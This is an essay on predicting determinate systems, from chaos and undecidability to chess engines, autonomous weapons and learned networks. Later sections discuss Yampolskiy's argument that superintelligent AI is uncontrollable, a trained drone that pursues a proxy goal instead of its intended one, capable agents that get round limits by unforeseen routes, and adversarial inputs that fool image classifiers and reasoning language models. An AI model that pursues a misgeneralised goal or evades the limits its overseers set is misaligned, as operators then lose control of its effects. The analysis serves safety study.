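Suppose the tunnel drone measures the width of the entrance as a fraction of two metres and stores it as a number x between 0 and 1. At each junction it goes left if x is below one half and right otherwise. Then it doubles x and keeps only the fractional part, so 0.6 becomes 0.2. Mathematicians call this doubling step the *doubling map*.

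An entrance 60 centimetres wide gives the values 0.30, 0.60, 0.20, 0.40, 0.80, 0.60, 0.20. An entrance 62 centimetres wide gives 0.31, 0.62, 0.24, 0.48, 0.96, 0.92, 0.84. The drone makes the same first six turns in both cases, but at the seventh junction it goes left in one and right in the other.

Any error in the operator's measurement of x doubles at every junction. An error of one millionth grows to more than one half after 19 junctions, because 2 to the power of 19 is 524,288. By then she cannot tell which half of the range x is in. With an instrument a thousand times more accurate, the error takes 29 junctions to reach one half, so she can predict only ten junctions further.

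The reason is that doubling a number moves its binary digits one place to the left, and keeping the fractional part deletes the digit that crosses the binary point. The drone's first turn therefore depends on the first binary digit of x, its second turn on the second digit, and so on. An operator who knows twenty digits can predict the first twenty turns, but to predict fifty she would have to measure the entrance to within roughly the width of a proton.

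Growing errors alone do not produce this effect. If the drone doubled x without discarding the whole-number part, the error would double each time, but so would x, and a measurement accurate to one per cent would stay accurate to one per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the example of a rule that multiplies a number by 1.1 at each step. Nearby values separate, but they all grow towards infinity and never return, so the rule is not chaotic. Chaos also seems to require folding, which brings the values back into a limited range. The doubling map does this by keeping only the fractional part.

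The meteorologist Edward Lorenz met the same difficulty in models of moving fluids. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) studied three equations for convection in a fluid layer with a temperature difference between top and bottom. Almost none of their solutions repeated themselves. He also argued more generally that such behaviour makes prediction hard. A system whose variables stay within fixed limits must keep returning very close to some states. If nearby states always stayed close, the system would then repeat its earlier history almost exactly. Nearby states must therefore drift apart in a system that never settles into near-repetition. Lorenz allowed for a mathematical exception, but did not think real fluids displayed it. Since every real observation contains some error, he concluded that an acceptable forecast of the exact state in the distant future may be impossible.

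Lorenz (1975) later stated the result for any series of measurements. If the instruments are imperfect, the predictability of the non-repeating part of the series falls to zero as the forecast reaches further ahead, whatever the forecasting method. The repeating part remains easy to predict. For example, we can say without a weather model that next July in London will be warmer than next January.

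Philosophers disagree about what chaos adds to the ordinary observation that errors can grow. Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, distinguishes two ways a system can be unpredictable. In the first, the states compatible with the predictor's measurement spread out until they cover more than her acceptable margin of error. In the second, her measurement no longer affects how likely the system is to be in any particular region. Werndl argues that chaos brings the second kind. In a chaotic system, everything that happened sufficiently long before an event is approximately irrelevant to that event's probability.

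Suppose the drone's operator has measured the first twenty binary digits of x and has no information about the rest. She can predict the nineteenth turn with certainty, but her measurement gives her no information about the twenty-first. The chance of a left turn there is one half, the same as for someone who had never measured the entrance.

Whether a deterministic system looks random also depends on how finely and how often someone observes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* describes an idealised billiard table with a rounded obstacle that magnifies small differences each time the ball strikes it. If an observer records every thirty seconds which quarter of the table the ball is in, the resulting list will look random. If the observer instead divides the table into two-centimetre squares and records the ball's square ten times a second, the list will be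 far from random.

A chaotic system can still be predictable in some respects. Smith (2000) pointed out in *Disentangling Uncertainty and Error* that a forecaster with a perfect model can work out how accurate her first measurement must be to achieve a given accuracy at a given future time. She can also measure again. If the drone reports x to within one millionth at every tenth junction, her error never gets much above one thousandth between reports, and she can predict almost every turn for as long as the reports continue. Errors also don't always grow at the same rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on chaos gives a case in which an error grows by factors of four and three, shrinks to a third, then grows by factors of four and two. On average it doubles at each step, but a forecaster who knows the pattern can make a better forecast just before the third step than just before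 the first. The entry calls it a myth that chaotic systems are unpredictable, and cites the evening weather forecast as a counterexample.

In some systems, however, better measurement may stop helping. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* contrasts Lorenz's 1963 equations, where a small enough initial error allows a forecast of any length, with a more extreme possibility he described later. In that case, two states that differ only by a small observational error become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time, and reducing the error does not lengthen that time. Such a limit could arise if the first improvement in measurement adds one day to the forecast, the next half a day, the next a quarter, and so on, because all the improvements together would add no more than two days.

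How much chaos reduces input-conditional predictability depends on what counts as specifying the input. If the operator has the exact number that the drone stored, she can work out every turn by running a copy of the program on it. If she only has the width of the entrance to the nearest millimetre, she can predict the drone's turns at only about the first eleven junctions. Sending an identical drone in first would not help much, because it would measure the entrance slightly differently.

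Digital machines make exact copying possible. In the physical world, Turing wrote, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Machines that jump between distinct states do not magnify such small errors, because a slightly high voltage still counts as a 1. This protects only against errors too small to change the state. If the drone stores x as 32 binary digits and the operator has one of them wrong, she will get one turn wrong. Finite storage also makes the doubling map predictable eventually, because after 32 doublings no stored digits remain, x is zero, and the drone goes left for ever. Lorenz noted that any bounded calculation on a computer with a fixed number of digits must eventually repeat itself, though he thought this could be ignored when the possible states far outnumber the steps anyone will run.

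### Questions that no program can settle in general

Suppose the operator has the exact input and the complete program, so there are no errors to grow. She still has to work out what the program will do, and in the 1930s Turing and others proved that there are some questions about programs that no general method can answer. The best-known is the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish on a given input.

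The proof is by contradiction. Suppose there is a checker that takes any program and any input and always correctly reports whether the program finishes or runs for ever on that input. A programmer could then use it to write another program, called Contrary, which takes the text of a program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. If the checker reports that it would finish, Contrary goes into an endless loop. Otherwise, Contrary stops. Now suppose Contrary is given its own text. If the checker reports that Contrary finishes, it loops for ever, and if the checker reports that Contrary runs for ever, it stops. Either way the checker is wrong, so no such checker can exist.

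The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in the 1950s. *Rice's theorem* concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs, rather than its length or speed. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general method can decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

No general method can determine, for every drone, whether any scan would make it go right. A drone's instructions can start with any program and make the drone go right if and only if that program finishes. Determining whether such a drone would ever go right means determining whether the program finishes. A method that worked for every drone would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

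These theorems rule out a single method that works for every program, but many proofs about particular programs are still possible. If the last instruction before the motors replaces every "right" with "left", the drone never goes right, however complicated the rest of its code is. Software engineers can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and refuse to install any program that gets this result. Or they can write in a restricted style, for example with a fixed limit on the number of times each loop may run, so that every program is certain to finish.

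The theorems also assume a computer with unlimited memory. A machine with finite memory and no further input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it will repeat itself. In principle, an observer could find out which by running it. For the Manchester computer, this might take 2 to the power of 165,000 steps, which is too many to run in practice.

Undecidability rules out a general method for answering questions with words like "ever" and "any", when they cover an unlimited horizon or an unlimited range of inputs. It does not affect predictions about one input over a fixed horizon. If the drone must choose its turn within two seconds, anyone with the program and one particular scan can find out what it would do by running a copy for two seconds. But even a finite range of inputs can be far too large to check case by case. A scan of only 1,000 black or white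 dots has more than 10^300 possible versions.

Turing was unimpressed by the argument that people are superior to machines because they might see the answer where programs fail. Anyone who catches a machine giving a wrong answer has outdone only that machine, and nobody had proved that the human mind is free of such limits.

### Calculations without a shortcut

Even when a program is certain to finish, predicting its result can take a long time. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called a process *computationally irreducible* if there is no way to find its later states much faster than by running it step by step. His examples were mostly cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules.

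The most famous cellular automaton is John Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a square grid is either live or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. A child can apply these rules, but one starting pattern of five live cells, the R-pentomino, keeps producing new shapes for 1,103 steps before it settles into blocks, blinking bars and small shapes that glide away. People found that number by running the pattern, because it isn't apparent from the five starting cells.

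In the 1990s, the philosopher Mark Bedau based a definition on cases like this. He called a large-scale feature of a system *weakly emergent* if it follows from the small-scale rules and starting conditions but can be derived only by simulation. The rules fix such a feature completely, so it is not mysterious, but nobody can predict it without simulating the steps that lead to it.

Sensitivity to small errors is a separate obstacle from the lack of a shortcut, and a system can have either one without the other. The doubling drone magnifies errors as badly as any system in this section, but its rule has an easy shortcut. If its stored number is exactly 0.3, its values from the second junction onward repeat the cycle 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8. We can therefore work out that it will go left at its billionth junction without simulating the earlier turns.

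Showing that no shortcut exists is also hard. A faster method may exist even if nobody has found it, and a shortcut for one question may not help with another. An observer might have no quick way to find the state of a certain cell after a million steps, yet be able to prove immediately that a pattern cannot spread by more than one cell per step.

Irreducibility matters less than it first appears to someone who wants to predict from inputs, because she can run a copy of the system. The copy goes through every step, but it can do so on a faster computer or at an earlier date. If the drone takes two seconds over each decision and a computer at the tunnel entrance is ten times faster, the operator can have the answer 1.8 seconds before the drone moves, provided the drone's scan reaches her at once. When she asks about a hypothetical scan, the copy doesn't need to be faster than the drone, and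 engineers can run it on a bench the month before.

Without a computer, however, the sergeant who relies on her practised feel for the drone may no longer be able to predict its actions, because she cannot carry out a million steps in her head. Running a copy also predicts the action for only one input at a time. The copy has to match the original in everything that affects the action, including its internal state and any random element, which is harder with some systems than others. A language model, for example, may give different answers to the same text on two runs.

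### When the forecast becomes an input

So far, predictions have not affected what the system does. Suppose instead that the operators have to transmit a forecast of the drone's next turn before it moves, and that the drone is programmed to take the other passage. If they transmit "left", it goes right, and vice versa. No forecast they can transmit will be correct, although the drone is determinate and its rule is one line long.

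Operators can still predict this drone perfectly from its inputs, which include the forecast they transmit to it. An operator who is about to transmit "left" can write "right" in her notebook and be correct every time. Her only limitation is that she cannot make the transmitted forecast match the true one.

In 1965, the philosopher Michael Scriven described a similar case with a person instead of a drone. This person wants above all to do something other than what a predictor expects. Scriven supposed that the person could have the same data, laws and powers of calculation as the predictor. Even if the predictor keeps the forecast secret, the person can then work it out and do something else. Scriven concluded that some human behaviour would be unpredictable even if determinism were true.

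David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed, without checking, that both parties could have enough time to finish their calculations. To predict the agent, the predictor has to follow the agent's reasoning to its end. To frustrate the prediction, the agent has to follow the predictor's reasoning to its end and then act on the result. Suppose, for simplicity, that each needs more steps than the other takes. A predictor with two million steps can then predict an agent with one million, but an agent with three million can frustrate that predictor. Whatever amount one side has, some larger amount would be enough for the other. Scriven's argument requires a pair of amounts that is enough for both at once, and no such pair exists.

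According to this reply, nobody is unpredictable to every possible predictor, but an agent may be unpredictable to a particular rival. The same would be true of two drones that have copies of each other's programs and conflicting orders. One is ordered to take the same passage as its opponent, and the other is ordered to take a different passage. At least one of them has to act before it has finished simulating its opponent.

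Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers returned to the paradox in 2010 and distinguished predictors outside the universe from predictors inside it. They argued that determinism implies that an outside observer could in principle predict everything, but not that an inside observer could, because her prediction is itself a physical event and may affect what she is predicting. The outside observer resembles the intelligence Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in the early nineteenth century, which knows every force and the position of every body and so sees the whole future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism, no intelligence inside a world remotely like ours could have the computing power to predict that world's actual future.

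An operator is part of the same universe as the drone, but the drone cannot respond to her forecast if she keeps it to herself. The forecast can become false if it affects the drone's inputs, and operators often use forecasts this way deliberately. For example, an operator who foresees that the drone will enter a flooded passage may send a recall signal. The signal then makes her forecast false, although she correctly predicted what the drone would have done without it.

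Even a forecast that the system receives can be correct if the system's reaction changes gradually with the forecast. Suppose a hundred drones receive a forecast of how many of them will go left, and the number that do is 90 minus half the forecast. If the forecast is 80, only 50 go left, but if it is 60, then 60 go left and the forecast is correct. No forecast given to the contrary drone can be correct, because it has only two options and always picks the one not announced.

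### What determinacy leaves open

Whether a system is determinate depends only on the system, but whether it is predictable also depends on the observer. The doubling drone follows the same rule no matter who is watching, but an operator who has the stored number can predict every turn, an operator with a tape measure can predict about eleven turns, and a passer-by who does not know the rule can only guess.

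People can also predict a system well when it is not determinate. If a drone follows a known instruction at 999 junctions in every thousand and tosses a coin at the other one, a predictor who knows the instruction will be right 99.95 per cent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that, for humans and other finite agents, determinism and predictability are not logically connected.

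This complicates Wood's example of a determinate computer system in which each input has one clear output. "Clear" can mean unambiguous, which depends only on the computer, or evident to the people using it, which also depends on them. A thermostat's output is clear in both senses. When a computer runs a million irreducible steps on each input, its output is unambiguous but may not be evident to anyone until it appears.

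The thermostat still supports Wood's argument against treating every unforeseeable action as troubling. But its owner finds it reassuring because its rule is short and she knows it; determinacy alone would not reassure her. Determinacy gives even less support to his positive claim that responsible users should know what a system would do given various inputs. Somebody still has to obtain that knowledge by calculating, running copies or proving something about the program. If a manufacturer guarantees that the same scan always produces the same turn, the operator can expect a bench test to be repeatable, but she still needs to know whether anyone ran one and on which scans.

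## Knowing the result without knowing the moves

Someone who plays chess twice a year sits down against a strong chess program. She knows the rules and can see the whole position, which is the program's input. A faster copy of the program could be used to predict its next move, but she has to work it out in her head. She can't tell which piece the program will move next, but she can be almost certain that she will lose.

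The operators in the tunnel case could not foresee the drone's turns because they did not know what it would encounter. The chess player knows exactly what the program has encountered and still cannot foresee its moves. But she is good at *outcome prediction*, forecasting a result without forecasting the actions that lead to it.

### Why a weak player expects to lose

In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) asked what a weak chess player believes when he thinks Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is better than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. To predict either player's move, he would look for the best one he could find, so he would give the same answer for both. But he expects the game to end in one of the positions that count as wins for Kasparov. A vast number of positions meet that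 condition and a vast number don't, so he could turn out to be wrong.

His other example is a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. At each junction he can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right or go straight on, but he is sure they will arrive. To be sure of this, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city, but he doesn't need to know where the drive begins.

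The chess player relies on similar premises. The program's goal is to win, it plays far better than she does, and good play can win the game. Her forecast fails if any of these is false. A program that starts with only its king cannot win however well it plays, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. The program also has to be much stronger than its opponent. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by 3.5 to 2.5, according to the University at Buffalo's *Chess and Informatics*. Someone who knew only that the two were about that closely matched could not have forecast a single game with much confidence.

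The forecast of the result depends little on forecasts of the moves. Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) describes a randomised opponent that shows this. For any position, the weak player states how likely she thinks the strong program is to make each move, and a computer then picks moves at random with those probabilities. If she gives four moves probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, her uncertainty about the next move is about 1.85 bits, whether she faces the strong program or the randomised one. But she expects to lose to the strong program and to beat the randomised one, which plays worse than she does because it only sometimes makes the move she thinks is best, while she always does.

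If the randomised player makes the move she thought least likely, it is probably a blunder, but if the strong program makes it, it is probably a good move whose point she has missed. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article written for the explanatory website Arbital, explains that Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so an unexpected move must have scored better in its search than the move she thought best. Her 1.85 bits of uncertainty about the randomised player come from chance, but for a determinate program they come entirely from her inability to work out what its rule implies.

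Strictly speaking, her beliefs are inconsistent. If she multiplied her probabilities along every possible game, she would get the same chance of losing to each opponent, since the probabilities are the same at every position. There are far too many games for her to do this. Yudkowsky says the situation is possible only because he does not see all the logical consequences of his own beliefs. If she could do the calculation, she should distrust her guesses about the strong program's moves, since its past results are much better evidence about who will win.

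"Vingean uncertainty" describes how an observer becomes less sure of a system's exact actions, but more sure of the final result, as the system becomes more capable. The term comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected the story with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The Arbital article allows an exception for very simple, closed domains. In noughts and crosses, for example, a careful adult already knows how never to lose, so a cleverer machine can't surprise her with a better way of playing.

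Yudkowsky called it remarkable that anyone can foresee the end of a process without foreseeing its steps. A commenter replied that every thermostat is like this, since its owner can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on. He is right that a system doesn't need intelligence for its outcome to be predictable. The drone that follows the left-hand wall has no goal, yet it will also map the whole network. But the thermostat's owner could predict what it would do if she knew the temperature, whereas the chess player knows the position and still cannot predict the move. Only chess, therefore, poses a problem for Wood's demand for predictions from inputs.

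### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) had already used a chess computer to distinguish three ways of predicting a machine. Someone taking the *physical stance* traces the effects of electrical currents through the circuits. From the *design stance*, she assumes the parts work as intended and follows the program's instructions. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were too complex for either method to be practical. The third method, the *intentional stance*, is to treat the machine as a rational agent with information and goals and work out what such an agent would do.

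This method can often be used to predict actions as well as results. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, Dennett expects it to go for the cheese. He needs no experiments with mice because he can see that the mouse has only one sensible option. Many chess moves are equally easy to predict. If a player has taken the program's queen with a piece that the program can safely capture, even a beginner will usually guess the reply.

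Dennett conceded that the method fails when several moves are equally reasonable given the goals, or when the computer is better than the predictor at finding the best move. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) wrote that reasoning from beliefs and desires yields a decision in many instances but not all. It does not yield one for the weak chess player, who can attribute the goal of winning to the program but cannot work out what a player with that goal and that much skill would do. She can still use the attributed goal to predict how the game will end.

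Knowing a system's goal can let an observer predict the result without predicting the moves, because the system corrects for disturbances. If roadworks close the usual route to the airport, a driver heading there takes another. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes a passage in which Dennett describes patterns in human affairs that absorb "physical perturbations and variations". An observer who charts every physical movement would find it miraculous that so many different paths end in the same place, but someone who knows the goal would expect it.

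The intentional stance does not predict breakdowns. Dennett notes that its predictions fail if the design has a weakness, and that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction. If the chess program has a fault that makes it resign whenever a game reaches its hundredth move, the weak player's confidence is misplaced in long games, and she could not foresee this from the program's goal of winning.

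### Yampolskiy's impossibility proof

The chess player's ignorance of the next move has also served as a premise for pessimism. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claimed to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its final goals. He repeated the proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). It is short enough to set out in full:

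1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But by definition no person is that smart, so the supposition is false.

Step 2 is plausible for chess, but it holds only for a person working without tools. Anyone who could always name Deep Blue's move could play that move herself. She would need more than Deep Blue's skill, because she would also have to foresee its mistakes, as Yudkowsky pointed out about strong opponents in general. But a weak player with a fast copy of the program on her phone can predict every move of a determinate opponent without being any smarter. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* includes this restriction in its version of the argument, which says that programmers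 lose the ability to predict the moves "without machine aid".

Step 3 assumes that anyone who makes the same decisions as someone else is equally smart. That is reasonable if "smart" refers only to the quality of decisions. If it also covers how a person reaches them, someone who had memorised a huge table of positions and replies would be a counterexample, though no human could memorise such a table for chess.

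The proof also establishes less than its wording suggests. It concludes that a person cannot predict *all* of a system's decisions, but she might still predict nearly all of them, such as every move except one in a forty-move game. If step 1 supposed only that she predicts most decisions, the conclusion would be more worrying, but step 3 would no longer follow, because someone who is right about nine moves in ten may lose the game on the tenth. Yampolskiy accepts part of this, writing that his result limits how accurate prediction can be but does not rule out better-than-random prediction.

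A system can also be unpredictable without being smarter than the person trying to predict it. Yampolskiy himself quotes an Arbital article on a machine that surprises people because it searches among options they find hard to handle, even though it is less competent than they are overall. Similarly, the randomised chess player loses even though its opponents can't predict its moves.

He largely agrees with Yudkowsky about outcomes. He says that the developers of Deep Blue and of AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself chess and Go, did not know what their systems would do at each turn but could predict that they would try to win. He also reports work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, the grids of cells that Wolfram used as examples of processes with no shortcut to their result. They found that some of these processes become predictable when an observer describes only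 the large-scale pattern. A forecast of who will win a chess game similarly leaves out the individual moves.

Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will make completely safe AI impossible for ever. This conclusion requires the premise that a system is safe only if somebody can foresee each of its actions, which is false of ordinary chess programs. A program that can only display moves on a screen may make forty moves its opponent did not foresee without hurting anyone. His better argument is that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe. He does not say how he would measure "most" of an infinite set, and safety depends on which path a system takes, not on how many unsafe ones exist. But he is right that someone who has correctly forecast the result may know nothing about what will happen on the way to it.

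### The wrong goal, or the right goal by harmful means

How well someone can forecast the result depends on how well they know the system's goal. In chess, the rules define winning, and programmers build nearly every program to win. But a programmer could set the same search to look for the quickest way to lose. Unaware of this, the weak player would expect the equally skilled program to win, and she would be wrong. The program's skill would make her error more likely, since a clumsy program might fail to lose.

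An observer can't infer a system's goal from its competence either. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that two minds that are extremely good at predicting the world will tend to make the same predictions, because there is only one world to predict, but that two minds that are extremely good at steering may steer toward quite different outcomes.

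Suppose engineers train the tunnel drone by rewarding it for every metre of passage it scans. On the practice courses it always finishes with battery to spare and flies home, so the operators assume that its goal is to map the tunnels and bring back the map. If its goal is only to scan as much as possible, then in a larger network it will keep flying until its battery is flat, and the operators won't get the map. More success on the practice courses, where both goals lead to the same behaviour, would only have made the operators more confident that it would return.

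Some predictions about a system don't require knowing its final goal. The Arbital article on Vingean uncertainty describes a hypothetical case in which people find superconducting cables in a giant alien machine. They could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for. This works because many different goals call for the same means, but they couldn't tell from this whether the machine is dangerous to stand near.

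A goal that everyone understands correctly can still be reached by harmful means. The friend may get to the airport in time by driving through red lights. The problem doesn't arise in chess, because every legal move is harmless and only the result counts. In a later article, *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) describes a smart thermostat that keeps an office at whatever temperature feels like 72 degrees Fahrenheit to its owner. When the owner wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers as a result. Wood argues that the owner was still in control and simply forgot his guest, which may be true. But the owner could have forecast his own comfort perfectly, so the case also shows that a forecast of the intended result can leave out the result that matters most.

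Widening the forecast to cover the colleague's health as well as the owner's comfort requires more than knowing the thermostat's goal, because that goal does not include the colleague's health. The owner needs some other reason to believe that nothing bad will happen on the way, such as a stop that keeps the room from falling below 65 degrees.

### What the machine cannot do

A stop of that kind rules out some results whatever the moves are, though we still know neither the moves nor the result. Wood's later article relies on such limits to defend the use of weapons that nobody can supervise or recall after launch. A weapon with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building. A weapon without visible-light cameras cannot pick out people by race. If its makers program a weapon to shut down an hour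 after launch, Wood expects it to do so "absent some mechanical malfunction".

The range limit holds whatever rule the machine follows. Even if the operator is wrong about the goal and the rule is an opaque network, the city is still forty-five miles out of range. A limit on the available energy or explosive would still hold if the machine learned during use. Wood excludes machines that can do this from his argument because he thinks people lose control of them. He also lists limits that depend on more than hardware. Operators choose the place and time of an attack, and they set *targeting parameters*, the criteria an object must meet before the weapon engages it.

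Wood's main example is an imagined anti-tank weapon with millimetre-wave radar, microphones and seismic sensors. He notes that the Brimstone missile and the Brilliant Anti-Tank submunition already use these kinds of sensors. The weapon reliably tells tanks from cars, but it cannot tell tanks from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Wood thinks using it near an active building site would probably be unacceptable. On farmland, its operators might send it only at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be out on their machines but enemy tanks are still present.

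The operators do not know which tank the weapon will attack, or when, but they don't need to if every heavy vehicle it might find is a lawful target. The weapon can strike a bulldozer only if there is one within its reach. If the operators estimate from reconnaissance that the chance of this is one in a hundred, the risk of hitting a bulldozer is at most one in a hundred, however badly the weapon distinguishes bulldozers from tanks.

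But this calculation covers only bulldozers. The operators leave out cars because they believe the weapon would ignore them, which is a prediction about how it responds to particular inputs. The less they can predict about those responses, the more they have to restrict the weapon's use. Without the prediction about cars, they would have to keep it away from all traffic. If they also did not know whether it attacks people on foot, they could use it only where there was nobody, such as on an empty test range.

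Wood suggests that operators can also narrow the targets by requiring several sensors to agree. This helps if the sensors make different mistakes. A bulldozer resembles a tank to all three sensors in his example, so requiring them to agree would not protect it. Wood proposes adding a camera where tanks and bulldozers mix, which might prevent this mistake. He also considers switching off the seismic sensor on soft ground, where even a tank may cause little vibration. The weapon would then find more tanks, but it would have one less check against attacking other things.

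Limiting a weapon to one area protects people only if its operators know who is there. Farmers may harvest at night before a storm, and a family that has fled the fighting may be sleeping in a barn beside the tank. Wood accepts such risks and compares them to the risk that civilians are inside a building when a soldier throws a grenade at enemies firing from it. The comparison is fair if the operators' information is as recent as the soldier's, but when a weapon searches for an hour, people can arrive during that time.

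Limits can also break. A timer may fail, or a truck may carry a short-range weapon to within five miles of the city. Limiting the machine does not always limit the consequences either, because a single grenade could bring down the building if there were enough gas cylinders in the basement. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's warning that a sufficiently capable agent may succeed by a route that people did not imagine and would not recognise in advance. The same source allows that people can still be confident about well-understood domains; for example, even an arbitrarily clever agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. An energy limit relies on physics of that kind, whereas a list of forbidden actions relies on somebody having thought of all the ones that matter.

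### A predictable landmine

Before it proposed a prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross distinguished two senses of predictability in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report on an expert meeting. In the *narrow* sense, predictability is knowing the process by which a system functions and carries out a task. In the *broad* sense, it is knowing the outcome that will result from activating the system, which is close to Holland Michel's predictability of effects.

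An anti-personnel landmine is highly predictable in the narrow sense because it explodes when anything over a certain weight presses on it. It is highly unpredictable in the broad sense, though, because nobody knows who will step on it or when. The ICRC makes the same point about loitering weapons that circle until they detect a certain type of radar signal and then dive at the source. The user knows what will trigger the attack but not which radar it will hit or whether civilians will be nearby.

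The ICRC defines predictability in the broad sense as knowing how a weapon will function, including its effects, "in any given circumstances of use". The word "circumstances" is ambiguous. If the circumstances include a child stepping on the mine, the effect is easy to predict. The mine is unpredictable only if "circumstances" means what the user knows when he lays it, such as the field and the season. The ICRC must intend the second meaning, since its complaint is that the user does not know who will come along.

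For a weak player, the chess program is the reverse of the landmine, because she has little idea what move it will make but no doubt that she will lose. The landmine also counts against the stronger reading of Wood's standard, on which knowing what a system would do given various inputs is enough for responsible use. Soldiers who laid mines knew this about them, but couldn't control who would walk there in the following years, and a mine that stays active for years has no useful time limit.

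The ICRC agrees with Wood that limits on task, place, time and environment make the consequences of using a system more predictable. It notes that armed forces already restrict most autonomous weapons in these ways, using them mainly to defend ships, bases or territory against incoming projectiles, often at sea, and switching on the autonomous modes for limited periods. But it expects such limits to reduce unpredictability only to some extent, and doubts that autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war except in the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments. Wood is more optimistic about how many situations operators can make simple enough. They disagree partly about facts, such as how often there are people in a field that was thought to be empty.

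Wood's own standard also looks different in his 2026 article. In 2024 he asked whether people can predict what will happen given various inputs. The later article describes a system as under meaningful human control if its user can "reasonably foresee the outcomes it will bring about" and knows how to set constraints that narrow those outcomes. A user can sometimes meet both conditions without being able to say what the system would do given a particular input.

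Operators therefore do not always need to know how a system will respond to its inputs to use it responsibly. If the tunnel drone is light and unarmed, and the tunnels are sealed, empty and of no value to anyone, its operators can send it in without knowing how it would respond to any particular scan. The worst they can expect is to lose the drone. If miners are trapped in the tunnels, the operators need to know what the drone would do on meeting one.

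## Whether the actions of learned systems can be predicted from their inputs

Suppose the drone that looks for the trapped miners runs on a trained network, and on every practice flight it stopped and signalled when it found a person. Its operators want to rely on the rule "If it finds a person, it stops." The rule describes a situation, but the network receives scans, and a man lying under a blanket produces a very different scan from a man standing beside a lamp. The drone may stop for one and fly past the other, although anyone would describe both as "a person in the passage".

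This objection to judging a learned system by what it would do given its inputs is the hardest to answer, because nobody can go through the inputs one by one. The objection doesn't apply to the thermostat, because its rule uses the same temperature that its owner reads off the dial.

### Small changes that add up

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make image classifiers give the wrong label by changing a picture too slightly for anyone to notice. Researchers call such altered pictures *adversarial examples*. The best-known one comes from a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy. A network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. They then added a faint pattern that left the photograph looking the same to a person, and the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence.

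Goodfellow and his co-authors attributed the effect to how networks add up many small contributions. Imagine that the drone's scan has 10,000 points, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The network multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, the drone treats the passage as blocked and turns back. Suppose a heap of rubble scores 0.3, so the drone turns back.

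If the brightness falls by 0.005 at every point with a positive weight and rises by 0.005 at every point with a negative one, each point lowers the total by only 0.00005. Together, the 10,000 points lower it by 0.5. The heap then scores −0.2, and the drone flies into it. A person looking at the scan would not see a half per cent change in brightness.

If the 10,000 points shift by the same amount in random directions, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.005, a hundred times less than before. Engineers could add random noise to the scan for a year and never see the drone fly on, even though a harmful change of the same size exists for this heap.

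Certain patterns can fool a network, and how much this matters depends partly on who chooses the inputs. Dust in a mine is unlikely to settle into such a pattern by chance, but an enemy who wants a weapon to overlook his tank can search for one and paint it on.

The example also suggests a partial remedy, which is to prove that small changes to the input cannot change the drone's action. If every point shifts by less than 0.003, the total must fall by less than 0.3, so the drone will still turn back. Real networks are more complicated than a single sum, but engineers can prove similar guarantees for some of them. Such a proof covers every input within the margin, including those nobody has tested. But two heaps of rubble differ by far more than 0.003 at most points, so a guarantee about one does not cover the other.

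Language models have a similar weakness. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Meghana Rajeev and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems. They used a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, to search for sentences that caused wrong answers, then tried them on DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Adding the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer, although it did not change the problem. Newer models may not be affected by that sentence, but developers would have to test whether other sentences have the same effect.

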